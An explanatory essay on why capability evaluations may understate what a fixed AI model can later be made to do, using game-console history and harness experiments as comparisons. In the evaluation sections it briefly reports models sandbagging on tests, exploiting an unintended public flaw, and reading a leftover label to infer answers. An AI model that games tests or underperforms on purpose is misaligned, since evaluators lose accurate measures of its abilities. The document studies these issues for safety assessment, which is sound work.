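# Why capability evaluations may understate what a fixed AI model can later be made to do

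## What an evaluation measures, and what can change while the model stays the same

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have tested them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The results help the companies decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it.

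Users may work with the same weights for months or years after an evaluation. They keep finding better instructions, tools and control programs for the model, much as programmers got more out of game consoles long after launch, though the hardware hadn't changed. A test score can therefore be accurate when the test is run and still understate what people will later get the model to do. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is, partly because "the model's capability" can refer to several different things.

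### Tests and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks that stands in for a harmful activity, since testers can rarely run the activity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an amateur who builds a bioweapon with a model's help. Testers can't run that scenario, but they can check whether the model helps an amateur answer multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. Other tests use free-form answers that an expert marks, or have the model carry out a task on a computer.

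The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. Shah and colleagues place this level where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

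Developers write their thresholds in words, so they also have to choose a score on each test that counts as a sign that a model has reached one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports four tests for the company's "High" biology threshold, which concerns meaningful assistance to novices in creating known threats. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that people mostly learn on the job. OpenAI set the mark at 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted every such refusal as correct, the score rose by the equivalent of 16 questions to 90%, which was above the mark, although the model and its answers were the same. On a test about faults in published lab protocols, Astra scored below the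 54% mark under either scoring method. It exceeded the marks on the other two tests, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High.

A developer may also choose to act before a score reaches the threshold. The gap between the two, called a safety margin, allows for what the test may have missed.

### Success and failure are unequal evidence

If a model exploits a flaw in a program, it has shown that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of it. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of one class of memory flaw in a security benchmark. That result was accurate for the way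 the model was used, but when researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model different tools and working methods, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

A low score alone does not show why a model did badly. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that the model may lack the ability, may have misunderstood what the tester wanted, or may have the ability while its safety training suppresses it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Elicitation is the work of ruling out causes other than a lack of ability and getting a model to show the most it can do.

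High scores also need checking, because a model may succeed by doing something other than what the test was meant to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the figure may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw that was already public, and exploited that one instead. In a protein test, some interim versions of the model worked out how many of the candidates were correct from a label the testers had left in the environment.

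The asymmetry already affects decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. It tightened its controls on that basis, and concluded a month later that Astra had reached the threshold. A finding that a model is below a threshold is harder for outsiders to audit. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reviewers agreed that Anthropic's model probably fell short of the company's CB-2 threshold. They also suspected poor elicitation in one of the automated tests, but could not settle the point without more information.

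### What surrounds the model

A language model by itself only turns text, called the prompt, into more text. It reads and writes in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Runtime compute, or inference compute, is the computing used to run the model rather than to train it. It grows with the number of tokens and attempts. A tool is another program, such as a web search or a debugger, that the model can use by writing a request in an agreed format.

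The harness is the program around the model that carries out those requests, gives the model instructions and tools, manages its memory and controls when the model stops. Many papers call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely people in the field use both words. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" to mean the separate infrastructure that runs and grades the tests.

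Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to fix a bug in an app's login code. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model outputs a request to open a file. The harness opens it, adds the contents to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to run the project's tests, so the harness runs them and adds the error message to the prompt. The model writes a correction, and the harness saves it and reruns the tests. A formatting check fails, so the cycle repeats. The harness ends the loop when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool request. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence, in which the model does the reasoning at each step and the harness handles the commands, the permissions and the stopping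 point.

None of this changes the weights, but without the tool that runs the tests, the same model would have to submit its first attempt unchecked. How the harness chooses which text to keep in view also matters, because a model can take in only so much at once. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI improved its harness while people were using it, finding some of its methods for managing this text and avoiding wasted computation only after users reported bugs.

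### The score as a function of two things

When the test and its marking rules are held constant, a score depends on both the model and the setup, written S(model, setup). The setup includes the prompt, tools, harness, runtime compute and number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability.

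The notation makes it possible to define the elicitation gap. Call the model m and the tested setup s₀. Let A(b, t) be all the setups that an actor with budget b can reach by date t. Then

elicitation gap = [the highest S(m, s) for any s in A(b, t)] − S(m, s₀)

The budget and the date are needed because the gap has no definite size without them. Shah and colleagues concede that there will always be some further way to improve a model's score, so testers have no natural place to stop. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do without those limits. Measured this way, the gap is smaller for a lone amateur than for a state with many hackers. It can be negative if the testers spent more than the actor could.

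The gap has two parts. One comes from setups that existed at the time of the test but that the testers did not try, and the other comes from setups developed later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 30% in the developer's test, that the best setup then in existence would have given 45%, and that a harness written a year later gives 60%. More effort before release could have found the first 15 points of this 30-point gap, but testing with the methods available then could not have found the other 15. Falling prices make the distinction somewhat less clear, since a setup that was known but too expensive at the time of the test may fit the same budget a year later.

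Researchers cannot observe the full gap because nobody can search every setup, but they can observe the post-release gain, which is the extra performance people get from a fixed model after its release. This includes gains from old methods discovered late and from newly invented ones, but not from methods no one has found yet.

### What counts as the same model

A model is fixed as long as its weights do not change. Product names don't reliably show whether the weights are the same. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are Anthropic's names for two configurations of one model. Safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity are switched on in Fable and lifted in Mythos. One name can also cover different versions of a model. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them, and may differ from the figures it published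 at launch.

A provider's update can change a model's weights without changing its name. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, also changes the weights. Both can make a model more dangerous, and many researchers count fine-tuning as a form of elicitation. But the result is a different model, m′, and its gains need to be counted separately. If m′ in a new setup outscores m in the old one, running m in the new setup shows how much of the gain comes from the setup. Any further gain by m′ in that setup comes from the new weights.

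### Three sources of gain

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from the base model, and argue that governance has to cover more than the model to address them. They distinguish three sources of these gains.

*Inference gain* comes from using more compute at runtime. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

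*Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain, but the definition of a fixed model given above excludes it.

*Asset gain* comes from special resources that the developer and its testers do not have. For example, an intelligence service could give a model its private stock of undisclosed software flaws. Such gains are very hard to estimate from outside, because testers would need the secret material to measure them. An ordinary actor also cannot buy these assets, so "budget" in the definition of the gap has to mean access as well as money.

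Real systems combine the three. A hacking agent may get its method from the harness and use runtime compute to scan a lot of code, and their separate contributions may not add up to the total gain. To compare techniques, some researchers convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any harness or extra compute can achieve. They accept that many of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They think simple additions help less as models improve, while complex systems with many tools can help more. If they are right, the gap for an old model is not a reliable guide to the gap for a new one, which could be larger or smaller.

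### Does a harness reveal an ability or supply one?

Anwar and colleagues doubt that "elicitation" always draws out an ability the model already had, as the word implies. They describe a model that can add but not multiply until the prompt explains how to multiply by repeated addition. One could say that the prompt revealed an ability to follow procedures, or that it taught the model to multiply. They regard this distinction as an open problem, along with the related question of how to divide credit between a model and the tools around it.

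*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the "supplied" end. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion weights, look for them. The harness contained pattern-matching rules, hand-written attack inputs and a detector for memory errors, and the full system found all nine flaws. With the handcrafted parts switched off, the same model identified two of the nine faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws in the running program. Conventional software analysis accounted for nearly all of the full system's success. The perfect score means little by itself, because the harness had been refined over five versions against these same nine flaws, and a model this small is a poor guide to the leading ones. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, by contrast, general-purpose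 tools raised the score without containing the answers, so it is more natural to say that they revealed capability the model already had.

The difference matters for science because a skill in the model's weights should carry over to other harnesses and tasks, while rules written for nine known flaws may be useless against a tenth.

Whether a high score comes from the model or the harness matters less for risk. Someone who wants to break into a network uses both together, and the damage is the same whichever contributes more. The highest reachable S(m, s) covers both cases. The distinction does matter for thresholds, because Shah and colleagues define them relative to existing tools. If the harness would do as well with no model, or with a much weaker one, the high score is real but the model has added nothing to the danger. A tester who wants to know whether a model crosses a threshold therefore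 also needs to measure what the same harness achieves without it.

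## How programmers got more out of unchanged game consoles

A manufacturer sells a game console with much the same chips for years, while programmers keep writing new games for it. In the notation S(model, setup), the console corresponds to the model and the game program corresponds to the setup. If a later game does something the launch games couldn't, without any added hardware, the difference comes from the software.

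Programmers have described how they got more out of several consoles without changes to the hardware, and one manufacturer measured how much of its console's capacity was left unused by games.

### The Atari 2600: changing the picture while the television draws it

Atari released its Video Computer System, later called the 2600, in 1977. The designers wanted a cheap machine that could play the arcade games Pong, Tank and Jet Fighter, and perhaps a few later ones. Memory was expensive, so they included only 128 bytes, far too little to store a picture of the screen, and so a game had to instruct the graphics chip one or two lines at a time while the television drew the picture. The chip could show two eight-dot-wide "player" objects, two missiles, a ball and a coarse background.

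*Combat*, one of the nine launch games, used these parts much as the designers had intended. Its planes were fixed drawings. Bogost and Montfort explain in *Computing Makes the “Man”* that the program updated the planes only on every second line, which gave them less vertical detail than the chip could show.

Other programmers had found ways around the limits before the console went on sale. *Design case history* (Perry and Wallich, 1983) traces many of these tricks to the people and games they came from. For example, the console had a signal called H-move, which shifts an object left or right. Larry Kaplan, the first programmer on the project, found a use for it that the hardware designers had not considered. A program could send the signal at the start of any line, so it could reposition an object that the television had just drawn and have it appear again lower down. Kaplan used this in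 *Air-Sea Battle*, a launch game, to fill the screen with horizontal bands of objects.

Bob Whitehead found another trick for *Blackjack*, also a launch game. The chip could repeat an object up to three times across the screen, which its designers had added so that groups of biplanes could fight each other. Whitehead's program changed the object's shape after the television drew one copy and before it reached the next, so three copies of one card became three different cards. The timing was tight because the television's beam crossed three pixels in every processor cycle.

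It took longer for someone to combine the two tricks in a popular game. Rick Mauer did so in his home version of the arcade game Space Invaders, which the console history *Atari 2600* dates to 1980. His program drew both player objects three times to show a row of six aliens, then moved the objects down and gave them a new shape for the next row. The console had lost money in its first two years, and Kaplan believed it would have failed quickly without H-move.

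Some later tricks improved one thing at the expense of another. Flicker let a program show extra objects by drawing each one only in every second, third or fourth frame, but it could make a game unpleasant to play. Whitehead's "venetian blinds" technique made it possible to show the eight pieces in a row that chess needs, when the chip could manage six. He drew four pieces on one line and the other four on the next, so every piece had gaps but players could still recognise it. Atari's programmers had thought the machine would never play chess, and began to work on it after a customer sued because the box had a chess piece on it. Whitehead finished the display in two days, but his colleague Larry Wagner took two years to write the program that chose the moves.

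By 1982, David Crane could build *Pitfall!* around an animated running man who swings on vines and jumps across the heads of crocodiles. He had refined the animation over several months, and writing the game took about 1,000 hours. According to Retro Isle, the screen has a black bar on the left because the designers gave up part of the picture to gain processing time.

*Pitfall!* came out five years after *Combat*, but programmers had made some of the most important discoveries by the console's launch. They spent the rest of the time combining these discoveries, finding games that suited them and copying competitors. Whitehead, of Activision, said that experienced programmers could see how a new trick worked once a game using it was on sale. Perry and Wallich confirmed this when they found that two techniques Activision considered trade secrets were widely known in the industry.

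Decuir, one of the console's designers, recalls in *Atari Video Computer System* (2015), an article for IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine, that the engineers expected the console to last perhaps three years before Atari had to replace it. Production continued until 1989, and in 2010 a former Xbox executive brought a simplified version of a modern shooting game to the machine as a hobby project, *Halo 2600*. In 1983, game designers estimated that they had already exploited 70 to 80% of the hardware, but they had no way to check the figure. Whitehead told Perry and Wallich that whenever he and his colleagues found something new, they thought it was the last thing they would find.

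### PlayStation 2 and 3: processors with little to do

Programmers on Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, knew about the parts of the machine they weren't using. Its main processor had two vector units for the repetitive arithmetic that 3D graphics and physics require. Many developers found one of them, VU0, hard to use and didn't use it.

Sony had a special version of the PlayStation 2 that recorded more than 100 internal signals at every clock cycle. *Reaching for the Limits of PS2 Performance* (Lemarié, 2003) summarised two years of recordings that Sony's European support team had made of developers' games. On average, the games used VU1, one of the console's two vector units, 56% of the time and VU0, the other, only 2%. Most did not use VU0 at all, and the best performers used it up to 8% of the time. According to a forum summary, *Hard-Tuning the PS2 (great Euro GDC 2002 talk)*,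 a Sony programmer had said a year earlier that a typical game got only about 20% of the main processor's power.

Using an idle processor speeds up a game only if the game has suitable work for it and that work is what slows the game down. A game that used VU0 fully would therefore not necessarily run 50 times faster. Lemarié also warned that higher use of VU1 did not always bring better performance.

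It is more useful to compare games on the same machine. Most drew between 2 and 5 million polygons (the small flat shapes that make up a 3D scene) a second. The fastest game Lemarié's team had seen drew 7.5 million a second, or 125,000 in each of 60 frames. So about three years after the console's release, most games drew between a quarter and two-thirds as many polygons as the fastest. Some of that difference must come from the type of game, since a puzzle game doesn't need millions of polygons.

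Lemarié found that the main slowdown came from the processor waiting for data and instructions to arrive from memory. The compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, could produce "fast code" or "small code", and usually defaulted to fast. Switching to small code took one mouse click and could save up to 10% of the time, because small code fitted better into the processor's cache, a small store of quick memory.

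The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, relied even more on helper processors, which Sony called SPUs. The studio Naughty Dog made *Uncharted*, one of the console's best-known early games. In October 2007, just before the game came out, the studio said on the PlayStation Blog (2007) that it was using all the SPUs but had only begun to use the machine's power. Two years later, its co-president Christophe Balestra said *Uncharted* had used 30% of the SPUs, in an interview reported in GameWatcher's *Uncharted used 30% of PS3's SPUs, this time we're maxing it out* (2009).

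Neil Druckmann, lead designer of *Uncharted 2*, said in Gamasutra's *Naughty Dog* (2009) that the first game ran all its graphics work on the graphics chip and left the SPUs idle about 70% of the time. For the sequel, the studio rewrote almost all of its graphics engine and moved part of the work to the SPUs, which were then never idle. It used the extra capacity for better shadows, more convincing focus effects and more detailed animation.

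Druckmann said there was still room to optimise even after chip usage had risen from 30% to 100% in two years. A processor can be constantly busy running inefficient code. The figures measure how busy the chips were, and they come from a studio that was promoting its game. Nobody published a test of how much faster the new engine ran the same scene.

### The Nintendo 64: 26 years later

Nintendo released the Nintendo 64 in 1996. Its main processor shares one pool of memory with a second chip that handles graphics and sound. One part of that chip, called the Reality Signal Processor, runs small programs called microcode. For the first few years, only Nintendo's own software library could use this part, according to *How to Make a Nintendo 64 Game in 2026* (Szablewski, 2026). Nintendo later let game studios write their own microcode.

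Nintendo also improved its own microcode. By January 1999, its developer manual, *Graphics Microcode* (1999), described a tuned version that could hold more corner points of 3D shapes at once, and up to 18 nested movements and rotations, compared with 10 in the original. Another page of the documentation, *Using Microcode*, described the old version as obsolete and instructed developers to use the new one. Studios could adopt this improvement without having to discover it themselves.

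Hobbyists made the most striking gains. Kaze Emanuar builds new levels on top of *Super Mario 64*, a launch game for the Nintendo 64. Part of one of his levels ran at nine frames a second, and he said in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2024) that it now runs at 60. Most of his work deals with the memory that the main processor and the graphics chip share. When the processor fetches something from it, the graphics chip may have to wait, so even code unrelated to graphics can lower the frame rate. Emanuar rearranged the program so that whole tasks fit in the processor's cache, which left the shared memory free.

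Hackaday's *Optimized Super Mario 64 Offers Exciting Possibilities* (2022) adds that Emanuar set the compiler to produce smaller code instead of faster code. Lemarié had recommended the same setting for the PlayStation 2 in 2003, so part of a gain that took 26 years on one console came from a method that developers for another had known for almost two decades. Emanuar also fixed bugs and improved the methods for drawing scenes and calculating movement. Nintendo's team had worked to a deadline on new hardware, with much poorer compilers and modelling software.

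He also had help from other hobbyists. One identified the compiler that Nintendo had used. The group could then rebuild the game's source code piece by piece, by writing C code and checking whether it compiled to exactly the same bytes as the original. Emanuar had previously changed the raw processor instructions one line at a time. With the rebuilt source, he added a two-player mode in his first week of learning C.

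Reported gains vary widely. eXputer's *Modder Spends Weeks To Fix Entire Super Mario 64 Source Code* reports that the game ran up to six times faster, that levels roughly doubled their frame rate, and that frame time fell by 22.5%. These figures can't describe the same comparison, because a 22.5% cut in frame time raises the frame rate by only about 29%. The largest figures are best cases, and the jump from nine to 60 frames per second was in one of Emanuar's own levels, which demanded more than the original game did. He also used a memory expansion sold separately by Nintendo, which eTeknix notes the memory optimisations required.

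Dominic Szablewski's new game, *Xibalba 64*, shows how much easier programming for the Nintendo 64 has become. He got his existing game engine running on the console in a few evenings with Libdragon, an open-source library that replaces Nintendo's. The first version ran poorly. He spent another two weeks moving over the levels and enemies from his earlier browser game, then several months extending the game and speeding up its graphics, and it reached a steady 60 frames a second (Holwerda, 2026, *How to make a Nintendo 64 game in 2026*).

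### Where the gains came from

Four sources account for most of these gains, and each has a rough counterpart in work with AI models.

| Source | On consoles | With a fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Sony's advice on avoiding delays; Nintendo's decision to open up microcode | Guides to prompting, and details of how the developer trained the model to use tools |
| Shared code | Nintendo's improved microcode; Libdragon | Harnesses that anyone can download |
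| Better tools | Sony's recording console; accurate emulators; the rebuilt source of *Super Mario 64* | Software that records a model's runs and compares different setups |
| Unforeseen tricks | Repositioning and reshaping objects in mid-picture on the Atari | A way of using the model that nobody had thought to try |

The reasons games improved varied from one console to another. *A Great Platform Studies Answer*, a post on Montfort's website, observes that Atari programmers had no compilers, shared engines or updates to the console's built-in software, so these can't explain why their games improved. Much of the gain came from programming tricks. On the PlayStation 2, by contrast, Sony knew exactly which parts of the console were idle but had difficulty getting developers to use them.

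If a gain comes from documentation or shared code that the developer already has, testers could get it before release by asking for the material. More effort can close this part of the elicitation gap. Nobody could have told Kaplan about his use of H-move, but he found it while working on a launch game, so even an unforeseen trick need not take years to find. Testers who spend time exploring a model may find some of what later users would find, though they can't know what share.

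Whitehead thought he was finding abilities rather than inventing them, and described a new trick as "something the computer has always been able to do". That description fits a processor, whose instructions are all known, better than a language model, which may learn something new from its prompt.

### When the cartridge contained extra hardware

Some late games used hardware that the original console didn't include. Starpath sold a module for the Atari that plugged into the cartridge slot and added 6 kilobytes of working memory, 48 times what the machine had. Programmers used it for finer pictures and for tricks that would not otherwise have fitted. Other companies put extra circuitry in the cartridge to get around the console's limit of 4 kilobytes for a game program. When the program read from a particular address, the circuit switched the processor to a different section of the cartridge,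 a method called bank switching. By 1983–84, games used more than four times as much storage as the launch games had, so some of the gains between a 1977 cartridge and a 1984 one came from cheaper chips rather than from the programmers.

Better programming sometimes made the extra hardware unnecessary. Wagner's chess game originally took 6 kilobytes and needed bank switching. Whitehead shrank it to fit a normal cartridge before it went on sale.

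Extra hardware resembles the outside tools that a harness gives a model. A fair comparison of programming skill uses only the bare console, but a risk assessment should include these additions, because an attacker can connect a model to a database or a debugger as easily as a player could plug in a cartridge.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Frames per second, idle processors and rows of aliens have no common unit. Chess has one because players and programs receive ratings based on their results against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the game points, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead.

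In 2020, a hobbyist used this scale to estimate how well Stockfish 8, a program released in 2016, would have played on an old computer. The hobbyist simulated older processors by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine to what they would have managed in a tournament. Thousands of games between faster and slower versions then showed how many rating points Stockfish lost with each reduction.

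| Processor speed (millions of instructions a second) | Estimated rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3,407 |
| 1,092 | 3,181 |
| 68 | 2,831 |
| 4.3 | 1,910 |

A good home computer of 1994 ran about 70 million instructions a second, which is enough for Stockfish to play at close to the rating of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, of about 2,850. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it used 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. The experimenter concluded that better software was worth up to ten years of hardware progress, or between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing. This is similar to a compute-equivalent gain, but measured in machine speed instead of training compute.

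Modern chess programs had a smaller advantage over old ones on the slowest computers, because a processor that can examine very few positions can't do much with a better method. If models behave in the same way, a weak one may gain little from an elaborate harness, as Goemans and colleagues also suspect. Leela Chess Zero, which uses the newest method, a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a computer from the 1990s. Similarly, a harness designed for this year's models may work poorly with last year's.

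One weakness of the estimate is that the experimenter gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, while a contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalled that home computers of that period had 4 to 8 megabytes. The experimenter expected this to make only a small difference. In the same thread, someone estimated, without measuring it, that the later Stockfish 11 would have a rating of 2,900 to 2,950 on a mid-1990s Pentium, which broadly agrees with the experimenter's estimate.

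Most of the improvement was out of reach for anyone in 1994, whatever their budget, and so lay outside A(b, t) in the definition of the elicitation gap. Stockfish's programmers had two more decades of ideas about chess and far faster computers on which to test them. The result shows how much the programs of the 1990s left unused, but this could be measured only after someone had written a better program, and it doesn't show how much today's programs leave unused.

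### How a model differs from a console

A console's processor and memory have fixed speeds, so an engineer can calculate that some games will never run on it. Nobody can calculate such limits from a language model's weights. Larger gains are therefore possible with a model than with a console, although not necessarily likely. Testers also can't estimate future gains from how far a model is from its limit. Even for the Atari, a far simpler machine, the figure of 70 to 80% was only the game designers' estimate.

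A console game also has to finish each picture in a fraction of a second. The Atari's chess program got around this by letting the screen fill with random colours while it worked out a move. A model's user can give it more time, or run it many times and keep the best answer, without waiting for a new machine. This is a reason to expect larger gains from a fixed model than from a fixed console, especially as computing gets cheaper.

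Good methods should also turn up sooner for a popular AI model than they did for consoles, because more people are searching for them. About 40 companies made cartridges for the Atari by 1983, and Nintendo restricted access to part of its machine. A popular model has millions of users, who need no licence and can give it instructions in ordinary language.

People working with an AI model also have less time than console programmers did, because developers soon replace the model with a better one. Crane spent 1,000 hours on a game for a five-year-old console, but few people will spend that long on a harness for an outdated model. This reduces the gains observed after a model's release, but it may not reduce the gains that are possible. If a model's weights are public, someone can return to it years later with methods developed for its successors, just as Emanuar returned to *Super Mario 64*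 with better tools. If the weights are private and the company withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can do this.

Training may also produce some of the gain before release. A developer that trains a model to use tools in a particular harness has already done some of the work that console programmers did after launch, which should leave less for outsiders to find. Console makers have also tried to help developers make progress sooner. Push Square reports that Mark Cerny, who designed the hardware of the PlayStation 4 and 5, set out to reduce the time developers need to get a first image on the screen. However, a model trained for one harness may do badly in another. If the evaluation uses an unfamiliar harness and the public gets the intended one, the training widens the gap between the evaluation result and what the public can get the model to do.

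The programmers of a launch game needed something good enough to sell by a certain date and had no reason to find the console's limits. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities are supposed to look for the most a model can do. If they have enough time and access, their results should therefore be closer to the model's maximum than *Combat* or the original *Super Mario 64* was to its console's. A rushed evaluation may fall further short, as launch games did.

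A console runs the same instructions in the same way every time. Once Whitehead had shown how to change an object between copies, any programmer could rely on the technique in any game. A model's answers vary, and a prompt that helps it write code may not help it answer biology questions, so each discovery is less useful on average. The search for better methods is also harder to finish, because a method that failed on ten tasks could still work on the eleventh.

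Nobody has measured these effects well enough to add them up. The large number of users and the short life of each model suggest that most gains will come in the first months, whereas the Atari's games kept improving for at least five years. If a developer has trained a model for tool use and tested it carefully, the gain from a new harness alone is probably smaller than the improvement from a console's launch games to its late ones. It is harder to say this about the total gain, because the model could also be run with more computing power.

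### What the famous cases leave out

People remember the Atari because its programmers got so much out of it. Montfort and Bogost examine six of its nearly one thousand cartridges in detail in *Racing the Beam*, according to MIT CMS/W's page on the book. They had good reason to choose influential games, but such a selection can't show how much the average game improved.

How much more programmers could get out of a console also depended on its design. Mattel's Intellivision, the Atari's main competitor in the early 1980s, was more powerful, with far more memory and the ability to display a whole picture without help from its processor. The processor could therefore communicate with the video chip only between pictures, so programmers could not change colours or objects from line to line, as they did in many of the Atari's best games. Someone who had used the Atari to predict how much Intellivision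 games would improve would have expected too much, at least from tricks of this kind.

Sony's recordings give the best idea of ordinary practice because they cover many games of varying quality. Three years after the PlayStation 2's release, most developers still left VU0 unused, even though Sony had told them about it. The average user of a model may be just as slow to adopt better methods. But the most skilled users matter more for a capability threshold, because one group with a good harness could be enough to cause harm.

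The gains on consoles also can't be converted into test scores for AI models. Researchers can't infer from a sixfold increase in frame rate whether a model that completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks could complete 35% or 80% with a better harness (the software around the model). To find out, they have to keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the harness.

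## Controlled experiments that change the harness and keep the model

To measure what a harness adds, researchers give one model the same tasks in two or more harnesses and compare the scores. Reported differences range from zero to more than 50 percentage points. Much of this variation depends on the quality of the worst harness in each comparison. A better harness usually adds less than 10 points when the worst one works properly, but almost any replacement brings a large gain when the worst one is faulty or lacks something the model relies on.

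### GPT-4 in 2024: further training and a better harness

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work without human help, published an early experiment in March 2024. To estimate roughly how much safety margin an evaluation needs, it measured how far modest extra effort could raise GPT-4's score on 195 tasks. The tasks included repairing a server, building a small website and answering difficult science questions with web access.

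The researchers started with a plain harness that let the model run commands and Python code. With this harness, the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to continue text, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%.

They then kept the June 2023 weights and improved the harness. They switched to OpenAI's format for messages and tool requests, and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model picked the best. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points and the gain was not statistically significant.

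OpenAI's training changed the weights, so the rise from 5% to 30% is a difference between two models. Only the other 8 points are a gain from a fixed model, and they also depended partly on training, because the researchers had used 8,947 human ratings to fine-tune the model that picked the actions. Proposing eight actions at a time also took more runtime compute.

METR said its figures might be too high because it had favoured tasks on which its agents had some chance of success, which tends to exaggerate differences, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base version. It said they might also be too low because it had left many known techniques untried and had no direct access to the weights. It also warned that dangerous tasks might be less like the ones OpenAI had optimised GPT-4 for, which would leave outsiders more room to improve its performance on them.

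Two open-source harnesses that the researchers adapted for the test scored noticeably lower than their plain harness with the same model. A poor choice of harness can therefore lower a model's score, even when a more elaborate harness would barely raise it.

### Popular harnesses against plain ones

By 2026, AI companies were putting far more work into harnesses. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted about 12,800 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compared with 240 in a harness that had only a command line.

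In February 2026, METR tested whether this engineering helps by comparing time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before the harness carries one out.

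To see how much the result depended on the particular tasks, METR resampled its data many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex came out ahead in 14.5%, which somewhat favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers looked for technical faults wherever a company's harness did much worse than their own, and rescored some correct answers that the marking program had rejected over stray spaces. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The comparison still has a weakness, because companies design these harnesses for use with a person who checks on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. The test also used the general GPT-5 model, though GPT-5-Codex might have worked better in Codex.

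*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 80 programming tasks, each run twice in each harness. Most tasks came from private code and the rest from recent contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Compared with their scores in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. The companies' harnesses therefore had no clear advantage on average, but differences of several points remain possible.

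For Opus, the average combines two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks that involved changing existing software, and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm it. The selection of tasks is also unusual, because in a trial run the two companies' agents had disagreed on 30% of them, compared with 9% of the full collection.

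The neutral harness was also slower. With Opus, 32 of its 160 runs reached the 20-minute limit, compared with one run for Anthropic's harness. In 11 of the 32, the model had already written a correct solution when time ran out. An evaluator who counts every unfinished run as a failure would miss these solutions.

### Similar scores at very different cost

Open-source harnesses can differ far more in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of them in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. For each task solved, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose.

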